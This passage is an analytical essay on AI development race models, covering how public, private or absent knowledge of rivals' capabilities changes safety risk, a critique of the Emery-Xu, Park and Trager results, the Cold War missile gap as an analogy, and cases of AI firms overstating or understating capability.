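The risk also depends on the number of developers. Under public information, adding rivals always raises it, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. Under private information, adding rivals can raise or lower it, depending on µ. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. If µ is 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to about 1%, because five developers are unlikely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging developers to merge.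 Splitting them up would help only in unusual cases, and the separated teams would have to forget each other's capabilities.

### A race that the best score always wins

In the model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.5 and a safety of 0.2, while the runner-up has a capability of 1.3 and a safety of zero. If the leader raised its safety to 0.21, the runner-up would win for certain and then cause a disaster. Nobody in a real race could calculate so exactly how much one extra precaution would reduce their chance of winning.

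The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that this cliff drives much of the race to cut safety. If two developers are equally capable, the one just short of the winning score can gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety, so each has a reason to keep undercutting the other. The post observes that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities partly smooths the cliff, since a developer that doesn't know the winning score can't tell how small a cut would be enough, but making capabilities public brings the cliff back.

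A reply to the post argues that such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and the runner-up can still earn a lot. But the model already covers a valuable second place through low enmity, and even at an enmity of 0.5, public information is more dangerous than private information when µ is 2. Uncertainty about the winner is a stronger objection. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model and found that public information is more dangerous only when luck plays a small part.

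### When the losers' safety also matters

The model counts only the winner's precautions, but a developer can cause an accident without finishing first. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the space race, in which the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 before succeeding two months later. If every test carries some danger, the loser's safety matters too.

In an extension of the model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety level and the loser's. With no information and no luck, the equilibrium safety level for two developers is µ(w + (1 − w)(1 − e))/(2e), where w is the weight on the winner's safety. If both levels count equally, the risk with no information in the top row of the table rises from zero to 50%. A developer's precautions slow it down as much as before but do only half as much to prevent a disaster if it wins, so it takes fewer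 precautions and relies on its rival's.

This version seems closer to current AI development, in which several companies run powerful internal models at the same time. If so, the original model understates the danger, and its prediction of full safety for ignorant developers may result from counting only the winner.

### One choice, made once

Each developer in the model picks its safety level once and keeps it until the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers could reach the same equilibrium gradually, with each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. But developers that can respond to each other can also reward restraint. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, players responded most strongly to their opponent's last move, a behavior the model can't capture because its developers choose only once.

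In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, so either can pause, watch what the other does and start again. Hiding internal capabilities makes it harder to sustain a slower pace in this model, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival can react. Secrecy could not cause this harm in a model where firms don't react to each other.

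A commenter in the discussion thread *AI arms race* raised a different problem with the single choice. A company might become much more careful partway through if its leaders came to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. The commenter was therefore sceptical that developers become more dangerous as they learn about their own progress. The model leaves out this possibility because capability affects only who wins. In the model, a very powerful system is no more dangerous than a weak one built with the same precautions, so a developer learns nothing about the danger from discovering its own capability.

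### Ignorance of one's own capability

In the model's safest scenario, developers don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

That is much less true of the leading developers in 2026, which closely track their own models' loss and test scores. They still don't know how far they are from the most advanced systems they hope to build, but they have a good idea of what they can already do. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the no-information scenario as a lower bound on what competitors know, since real competitors usually have at least some understanding of how to build the technology.

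Secrecy can't recreate that ignorance, because developers that stop publishing their results still know them. It moves a race from public to private information, which in the top row of the table lowers the risk from 42% to 33%, not to the 0% in the first column.

### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, making it harder for developers to reach agreements when they need them. An agreement, such as one for all developers to stop, could take them out of the equilibrium altogether. An EA Forum post warns that if the model's result led developers to widely believe that ignorance was safer, they might adopt a culture of secrecy and trust each other less.

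The model treats enmity as fixed, so it leaves out any effect of secrecy on enmity, but its formulas show how large that effect would have to be to cancel secrecy's advantage. In the race with full enmity and a µ of 2, keeping capabilities private gives a risk of 33%. Making them public gives the same risk if openness also lowers enmity from 1 to about 0.76. If openness lowers enmity further, it is the safer policy, even though the model seems to favour secrecy in this race.

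## A second model: when public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk

In the first model, the developer with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to test how much the results depend on this assumption. Their paper, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (online in 2023, in print in 2024), describes two states racing to build a dangerous weapon, but in an EA Forum summary Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply the same model to AI companies. They conclude that making capabilities public usually lowers the risk unless luck has little effect on who wins, but this conclusion rests partly on a formula that seems to be wrong.

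### Adding luck

Capability (from 0 to µ), safety and enmity (e) work as they did in the first model, but there are always two developers. A developer's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. The first developer's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. Only the difference between k₁ and k₂ matters. If m is zero, each side wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows, the race becomes more like the first model, where the better performer always wins. These are the leader's chances of winning with two different leads in performance:

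| Decisiveness (m) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Luck matters most when rivals are close. Suppose two developers know they are equally capable, and both choose safety s. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut gains it mεes/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra danger in those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1.

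Two equal rivals with an enmity of 0.9 therefore take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and approaches zero as m rises further. In the first model, equal rivals who know each other's capabilities take no precautions.

### Rivals who find they are close or far apart

As in the first model, revealing capabilities lets a leader be careful if it is far ahead, but leads both sides to cut safety if they are close. The table shows the probability of disaster for different gaps in capability when both developers know the gap and enmity is 0.9:

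| Gap in capability | No luck | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 25% |

Luck makes a close race safer and an uneven race more dangerous. When the gap is 0.8 and m is 6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.86 and wins 80% of the time. The laggard, who wins the other 20%, chooses a safety level of only 0.29.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that developers compete less when their capabilities are far apart, but at this level of enmity only the leader does. The laggard chooses a level of care slightly below the 0.37 it would choose if the two were equally capable. Public information makes uneven races safer mainly because the leader, which is more careful, usually wins.

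Other models also suggest that a laggard's response depends on enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind may therefore lead it to take more risk.

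There is little experimental evidence on this point. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a laboratory race and found only weak signs that leaders relax. On average, winners made unsafe moves more often than losers, as expected in a game where unsafe moves are faster.

### The published results

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three scenarios as in the first model. They find that risk rises with decisiveness when developers have no information or only private information, except where the risk is zero. With public information, risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by luck, though in their simulations it falls slightly once m passes 20.

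They also find that having no information is never riskier than having private information. A developer that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to gamble, and it knows its rival is equally uncertain.

Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on m. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft, plots a case where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. In that case, private information is more dangerous until m reaches 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. At an m of 4, the winner's average safety is 0.64 with private information and 0.69 with public information. At an m of 7, the figures are 0.55 and 0.53. The draft gives the enmity as 0.2 for these averages, but they match the plotted value of 0.9.

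Their explanation is that luck has the strongest effect on developers that know they are close to their rivals. A small cut in safety no longer guarantees winning such a race, so both sides quickly become more careful as m falls. With private information, a weak developer never learns whether its rival is close or far ahead, so it changes its behaviour more slowly.

### The boundary without luck

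The paper also gives the value of µ above which public information becomes more dangerous when m is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues print it as ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), but the cube should be a square.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show why. For two developers, when µ is at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)²/(3µ²) with private information and 1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) with public information. Subtracting the private risk from the public risk and multiplying by 3µ² gives 3eµ − e² − (1 + e)². Public information is more dangerous when this is positive, which happens when µ is greater than ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

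At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the printed formula gives 2.42 instead of 1.67. If µ is 2, it therefore wrongly implies that public information is safer. The risk is actually 19% with private information and 23% with public information.

The corrected formula gives the boundary only for enmities up to about 0.62. At higher enmities, the two risks cross at a µ below 1 + e, where a different formula for private information applies. With an enmity of 0.9, they cross at a µ of almost exactly 1.44. In the case the paper plots, both risks are therefore about 49.5% when there is no luck. Public information may be more dangerous at an m of 7, but this difference disappears as m grows.

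### A problem with the private-information formula

The printed cube is a small slip that affects only the boundary. A second problem affects the comparison itself. According to the paper, a developer with capability x and private information chooses the safety level

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉdc / F(x)ᵉ, up to a maximum of 1,

where the integral runs from minus infinity to x. F(c) is the probability that a developer's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. Without luck, the formula correctly gives x/(1 + e), as in the first model. With luck, it fails a simple test.

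When µ is so close to zero that all developers have practically the same capability, nobody has anything to hide, so all three scenarios should give the same result. With an enmity of 1 and an m of 10, the formulas for no information and public information both give a safety level of 0.20, but the private-information formula gives 0.14.

The proof in the 2022 draft shows where the difference comes from. Emery and colleagues treat luck as part of a rival's capability, as if the rival knew how lucky it would be when choosing its safety level. In the game they define, developers choose before they know their luck. The table shows the probability of disaster in the plotted case, with an extra column for an approximate numerical solution in which luck is unknown:

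| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, luck unknown | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

When developers don't know their luck, private information is safer than public information at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the switch at m = 6 disappears. This removes the main support for the claim that openness is better in less decisive races, though it doesn't prove that private information is always safer.

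Public information can still be safer than private information. In the first model, with µ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Since the second model approaches the first as m grows, public information must also be safer there at these values when luck plays only a very small part. The case for revealing capabilities is therefore clearest when the race is highly decisive and the developers are moderately hostile and cannot differ much in capability, which is nearly the opposite of the published advice.

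The error does not affect the calculation for equal rivals with public information. Luck still makes them more careful, because they gain less by cutting safety.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's safety counts too. They find that the risk grows in all three scenarios as the weight on the loser's safety rises from zero to one half.

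In the plotted case with no information and an m of 6, the risk is 5% if only the winner's safety counts and 48% if both developers' safety counts equally. When both count, each precaution does less to protect a developer's own victory and also helps to protect a rival's success. At an enmity of 0.9, a developer values the rival's success only a tenth as much as its own, so both developers take fewer precautions.

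Economists call this a public-good problem, familiar from pollution. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which Sandler notes that countries had cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the benefit stayed in the country that made the cuts.

The loser is also likely to be the weaker and more reckless developer, and its carelessness now adds to the danger.

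This effect is partly offset when enmity is below 1. A weak developer that expects to lose would then also benefit from a rival's success, so it has some reason to avoid an accident that could spoil that success. The most reckless developers may then be moderately capable ones, which have a realistic chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers in this situation should pay more attention to highly capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

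### Are AI races decisive?

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery and colleagues argued in 2022 that it depends on how developers make progress. If developers can reach transformative AI by training known kinds of model on more chips and data, the one with the most resources can be fairly sure of getting there first, and m is high. Luck plays a larger part if they need new ideas.

Progress since then fits neither description neatly. Developers have kept adding computing power, but much of their recent improvement has come from new training methods. In early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast as before. This break in the trend suggests that discoveries still matter and that their timing is hard to predict. But once a developer makes one, it may gain a dependable lead for as long as it keeps the method secret.

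Companies' leads in model capability have become short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes frontier performance as converging.

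Gaps between other groups have lasted longer. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Frequent changes of leader could happen without luck. If several equally capable companies release models in turn, each new model can take the lead because it is the newest. The figures therefore don't establish that luck matters a great deal and that m is low. They are better evidence that the leading companies are close in capability, which is when public information is most dangerous.

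These rankings also cover only released models. Anthropic's best internal model was about seven points ahead of its best released one on the company's own version of the index. The four-month gap between open and closed models was about eight points on Epoch AI's version. The two scales may not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that a company's hidden lead can be about as large as a visible gap that takes months to close.

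The model also depends on who wins the final prize, and the developer with the best AI system this month has not yet won it. A seven-week lead could be trivial if rivals can copy the leader's methods and share the market, or decisive if the leader's AI can speed up its own research enough to keep rivals from catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect developers to believe that m is high when they anticipate rapid progress or are confident about the remaining technical steps. They also suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned what building one would require. An AI race could change in the same way, so m could be high near the end even if it is low today.

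Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the first model's prediction. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path to advanced AI. Low enmity or fear of losing customers after an accident could also explain the companies' behaviour. The contest is also only one source of pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separately estimates the effects of the contest, impatience, and the danger that each developer imposes on others.

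If developers are as close as the rankings suggest, their safety level is given by 2/(em) and depends heavily on these unknowns. At an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.74 if m is 3, but only 0.11 if m is 20. Halving enmity doubles their safety level, up to the maximum of 1.

### Developers cannot choose what to reveal

In both race models, the developers don't choose their scenario. They can't decide to publish their capabilities, hide them or spy on a rival, and whatever they know about each other is true. They also know µ, e and m exactly. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure, espionage and private beliefs about m as subjects for later work.

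If developers could choose whether to disclose their progress, different facts would become public. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that news of a rival's progress encourages a developer to speed up if it can still catch up, and discourages it if the lead is insurmountable. A developer with an overwhelming lead would therefore have a reason to reveal it, while one with a narrow lead would prefer to stay quiet. Developers would then be most likely to volunteer the disclosures that make a race safer.

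However, rivals could draw conclusions from silence. If they expect any developer with a large lead to announce it, they will infer that a silent developer probably has a small lead or is behind. Keeping quiet would then no longer preserve the uncertainty of the private-information scenario. A developer that is behind would also have a reason to claim a large lead, in the hope that its rivals would give up.

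## The missile gap: false claims about strength and how rivals respond

In both race models, whatever competitors know about each other is true, so neither covers a competitor that lies. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union led the United States to believe that it had far more long-range missiles than it did. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hoped the claim would make the United States more cautious, but the Americans built more missiles.

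### Soviet claims and American estimates

Bird and Bird date the start of the deception to January 1957 in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents. That August, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but Khrushchev then claimed much more. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that the country had begun to mass-produce ICBMs.

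US intelligence agencies had few ways to check Soviet claims about missiles. The CIA had no officers running spies inside the Soviet Union, and its U-2 spy planes had photographed the missile test sites but not most of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles. In late 1957, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 ICBMs by 1960 and the US Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted as fact Khrushchev's claim that the Soviets were mass-producing missiles.

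The agencies issued a joint estimate in February 1960, from which the Air Force partly dissented. A CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection compares their forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| | Actual | Joint estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

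The joint estimate for mid-1961 was just as inaccurate as that of the Air Force, which has a reputation for inflating the threat. The agencies disagreed more in their later predictions for mid-1961. The Army and Navy predicted 50 missiles, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

Some of the evidence already pointed to a small force. In August 1959, a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had tested 25 ICBMs, fewer than the 30 to 40 the panel had expected, and concluded that they were not running a crash programme. By April 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. A CIA analyst, Roland Inlow, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies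 were looking in the wrong places, which nobody could refute without photographing most of the country.

The first successful US spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, reproduced by the Office of the Historian). The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50.

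According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use the episode to illustrate their race model, the United States had about 40 ICBMs by then. It had deployed its first in September 1959, four months before the Soviets, and never had fewer than they did. By the late 1960s it had about 1,000.

### Why Khrushchev bluffed

According to the Arms Control Association, when Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power".

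In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali argued that Khrushchev was bluffing from a position of weakness. Soviet records show that Khrushchev feared an American attack and was not planning one himself. In late 1959, he decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumer goods while his engineers developed better missiles, which would take years. Until then, he needed the Americans to believe that he was already strong. He also wanted concessions, especially over Berlin. The Soviets had used a similar trick in 1955, when they flew the same bombers past foreign officers repeatedly at an air show, leading American analysts to predict a "bomber gap".

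The bluff convinced many Americans, but Khrushchev misjudged how they would respond. The United States was richer and sure it could catch up, so it accelerated its missile program instead of giving way. Believing him also benefited the Air Force, which could ask for more missiles, and the Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, who could attack President Eisenhower for falling behind. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap but could not explain why in public without revealing how the United States spied on the Soviet Union, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

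Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the same panel, compared Khrushchev with Saddam Hussein, who let others think Iraq had weapons of mass destruction partly to deter an American invasion. The United States invaded anyway in 2003. Both bluffs were eventually exposed. Historians would not know about a bluff that worked and stayed secret, so the known cases probably make bluffing look less effective than it is.

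### How much the bluff explains

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that private information caused the build-up. The Americans raced because they thought they were far behind, and they might not have done so if the Soviets had proved how strong they really were. Historians and officials tell parts of this story differently.

Accounts disagree about how much Khrushchev's words mattered. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the alarm to the real surge in Soviet missile tests and space flight from the summer of 1957. Americans might have overestimated the Soviet force even if Khrushchev had said nothing.

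The United States deployed most of its missiles after senior officials knew there was no gap. Kaplan says they understood this by about March 1961, though Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, points out that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission late that year. By either date, the United States had deployed only about 40 of its eventual 1,000 missiles. Kaplan attributes the rest largely to domestic bargaining. The Air Force's bomber and missile command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the military chiefs 2,000 and the White House 600. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that 1,000 was the lowest number he could get the chiefs to accept.

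Emery-Xu and colleagues also date the build-up too early when they write that the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Minuteman missiles made up most of the force, and *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, written by the government's budget director in 1963, lists plans for 800 of them by mid-1965 and 1,000 by mid-1967.

The Soviet claims were false, which is a larger problem for the suggestion that backing them up could have prevented the race. The Soviets could have proved only that they had four launchers. That might have removed one argument for more American missiles, but it would also have exposed the weakness that Khrushchev feared the Americans would exploit.

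Events after the truth came out give some support to his fear of exposure. In October 1961, the deputy defense secretary said in a public speech that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had, so he had no reason to doubt this. According to Naftali, Khrushchev concluded that he needed another way to deter the United States and put pressure on it around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Naftali admits that Khrushchev had several motives, and thinks a private message might have been received better than a public speech.

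### Why rivals discount cheap talk

The usual explanation of why states mislead each other comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when both would do better to agree to a settlement that reflects the likely result and avoid the losses of fighting. Part of his answer is that each state has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent both. It may exaggerate to deter challenges or win concessions. It may also hide its strength so that a rival can't prepare, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

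In Fearon's model, state A decides how much disputed territory to seize, and state B then accepts the loss or goes to war. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B. Before A moves, B can announce what it would fight for, and it faces no penalty for bluffing. If A seized less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough whether it meant it or not. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. It seizes as much as it would have if B had stayed silent, and the risk of war is the same.

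A state that is telling the truth can also struggle to be believed. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Russia meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon acknowledges that words alone can convey information in some kinds of bargaining, and that a state may keep its word to protect its reputation if it expects many similar disputes.

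*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing for superhuman AI. It puts more weight on his other explanation for war, that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain.

Under Fearon's model, the Americans should have ignored Khrushchev's boasts. Many did not, but this contradicts the model less than it seems to. Anyone who ignored the boasts still had to rely on the other evidence, which in 1957 included a successful Soviet missile test and a satellite passing overhead. The United States was also not a single decision-maker like state A, and an Air Force general who doubted Khrushchev would have weakened his own case for more missiles.

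### Costly signals and verifiable disclosure

Suppose a developer would gain 30 if its rival believed it was far ahead and gave up. A developer loses nothing by announcing a big lead, so developers with and without one would both do it, and the rival would learn nothing. Suppose also that a developer with a big lead would lose 10 by staging a public demonstration, while one without would lose 50 because it would have to take most of its staff off other work. If the demonstration convinced the rival, the stronger developer would have a net gain of 20 and the weaker one a net loss of 20. Only the stronger one would stage it, so the rival could conclude from a demonstration that the developer had a big lead.

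This is a costly signal, an act worth doing only for a party that really has the claimed quality. It works because the demonstration costs the two developers different amounts; if it cost both 10, both would give it.

States can send costly signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that their leaders would be punished for breaking. Fearon warns that such signals can make war more likely. Mobilising an army, for example, shows that a state is willing to fight because it creates a risk of war. A similar problem could arise in AI if a developer released a powerful model early to prove its strength, leaving less time for testing.

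Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that the owner can withhold but not fake. For example, a developer could let an outside evaluator test its best model on questions the developer has never seen. The test need not be expensive, and a developer with a weak model can't pass it.

However, a state may have to reveal information that helps its rival in order to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have made concessions, and most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win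 without making the plan less likely to work. An AI developer faces the same problem if the only convincing proof of its lead would show rivals how to catch up.

### The German bomb, Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss three other weapons and space programmes in which competitors knew different amounts about each other.

During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany's secrecy was enough to cause alarm, without any false claims about its project. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this fear was one reason the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some unease remained until the first test.

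The German project was in fact far behind. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". (Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he said this to President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in 1945.) Yet the Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. By then the project was well under way and the United States was still at war with Japan. As with the Minuteman missiles, the United States did not abandon a weapons program begun out of fear of a rival when it learned that the rival was weak.

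The Soviets could not have faked Sputnik, since anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. Eisenhower had not been treating satellites as urgent, and his officials had underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch, the United States hurried to put its own satellite into orbit and did so within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a close race that public information made riskier, unlike the missile race, where information was private. However, Sputnik was launched on a version of the rocket that the Soviets had tested as a missile in August 1957, so the satellite and missile races are hard to separate.

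Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite, but many Americans took it as proof that the Soviets would soon have a large missile force. The rocket that launched it was too cumbersome to form a large force, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site. AI rivals could make a similar mistake if they take one impressive result as a sign that a developer is ahead in everything.

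South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and built six bombs between 1979 and 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing a race, but the case is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races. South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known, and the superpowers already had thousands. The programme was also only partly secret. In 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Both superpowers pressed South Africa not to use the site, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to the country. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first bomb thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission weapons.

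### Do rivals assume the worst?

Critics of secrecy argue that a developer that doesn't know how advanced its rivals are will cautiously assume they are at least its equal, and will cut its own precautions to keep up. If so, hiding capabilities would always make a race more dangerous.

In the earlier example, developer A has a 50% chance of being far ahead of developer B. The probability of disaster is 13.5% if A judges its chances correctly and 16.5% if it learns its actual position. If A instead assumes that the two are level, it hurries, and the probability rises to 30%. Disclosure therefore raises the risk slightly if A would otherwise judge its chances correctly, but nearly halves it if A would otherwise assume the worst.

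But believing that the race is close can reduce safety more than believing that a rival is ahead. In the race model without luck, a developer that knows it is level with its rival takes no precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, a developer that knows it is behind by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, because it is unlikely to win and would benefit from the rival's success. When enmity is as high as 1, though, the developer that is behind takes no precautions either.

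The historical evidence is mixed. American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles for years, partly because their early forecasts described how many the Soviets could build instead of how many they probably would. British analysts estimated the ICBM force more accurately from much the same raw intelligence. Secrecy has also made states complacent, as when Russia underestimated Japan and the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme. Officials seem most likely to assume the worst when their organisation gains from a high estimate, or when they would be blamed more for missing a threat than for inventing one. AI company staff who want more chips may likewise have a reason to describe rivals as close behind.

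Even rivals who assume the worst may not respond by cutting safety. The Americans responded to the missile gap by building more missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues offer no evidence that engineers took less care over each one. The German case is closer to an example of cutting safety, but the scientists still checked the most frightening possibility before the test.

If a developer does have this kind of pessimism, a rival can't correct it just by announcing that it is behind. A rival that was secretly ahead would say the same thing to make its competitors relax, so the announcement isn't credible without evidence.

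### Why AI developers might exaggerate

A company that seems to be ahead finds it easier to raise money, win customers and hire researchers, who like to work where the best models are. It might also hope to discourage rivals. Some critics suspect that even warnings about a model's dangers are a form of marketing. The best-documented exaggerations concern product launches.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The score put Maverick in second place. But Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. Meta's announcement disclosed this, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer, and the site changed its rules. When LMArena tested the public version, it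 came 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Researchers later found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch.

OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had built the test, found that it solved about 10%. The earlier figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and let it use more computation. But a competitor that relied on the announcement would have overestimated the released model.

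In both cases, outsiders found the discrepancy soon after the release, whereas Khrushchev's bluff lasted about four years. Competitors can test a released model themselves, so lying about one rarely helps for long. Claims about internal models are harder to check, which makes them more like Khrushchev's. No public evidence shows that an AI developer has exaggerated to make a rival give up. The missile gap suggests this would be risky, since rivals with money who think they can catch up may spend more.

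### Why AI developers might play down their strength

A developer that seems weaker than it is may attract less regulation and public alarm. Some laws depend on numbers that the developer itself calculates. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Rivals that think they are comfortably ahead may also feel less pressure to hurry. This would help the hidden leader and, in some races, lower the risk of disaster.

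There is little evidence that developers falsely claim to be weaker than they are. Kaplan warned of a possible loophole, in which a company makes its loss look worse than it is, but did not report that any company had used it. Anthropic came somewhat closer in August 2026, when it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Readers could not tell from this statement that the company's private estimate was only just short of doubling. But the statement was selective disclosure, not a false claim of weakness.

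The Chinese developer DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, a figure it said excluded earlier research and experiments. In early 2025, some American competitors accused DeepSeek of hiding how many chips it had, but they did not prove it. If DeepSeek did understate its resources, it would have been boasting about its efficiency as much as trying to seem weak, because a low figure would have made its techniques look better.

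The lack of known cases doesn't show that understatement is rare. Outsiders can test a product and find that it is worse than advertised, but they can't test a model they don't know exists. A developer that wants to seem weaker than it is also has little need to lie when it can say nothing about its best internal model.

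## Private estimates of the danger: the unilateralist's curse

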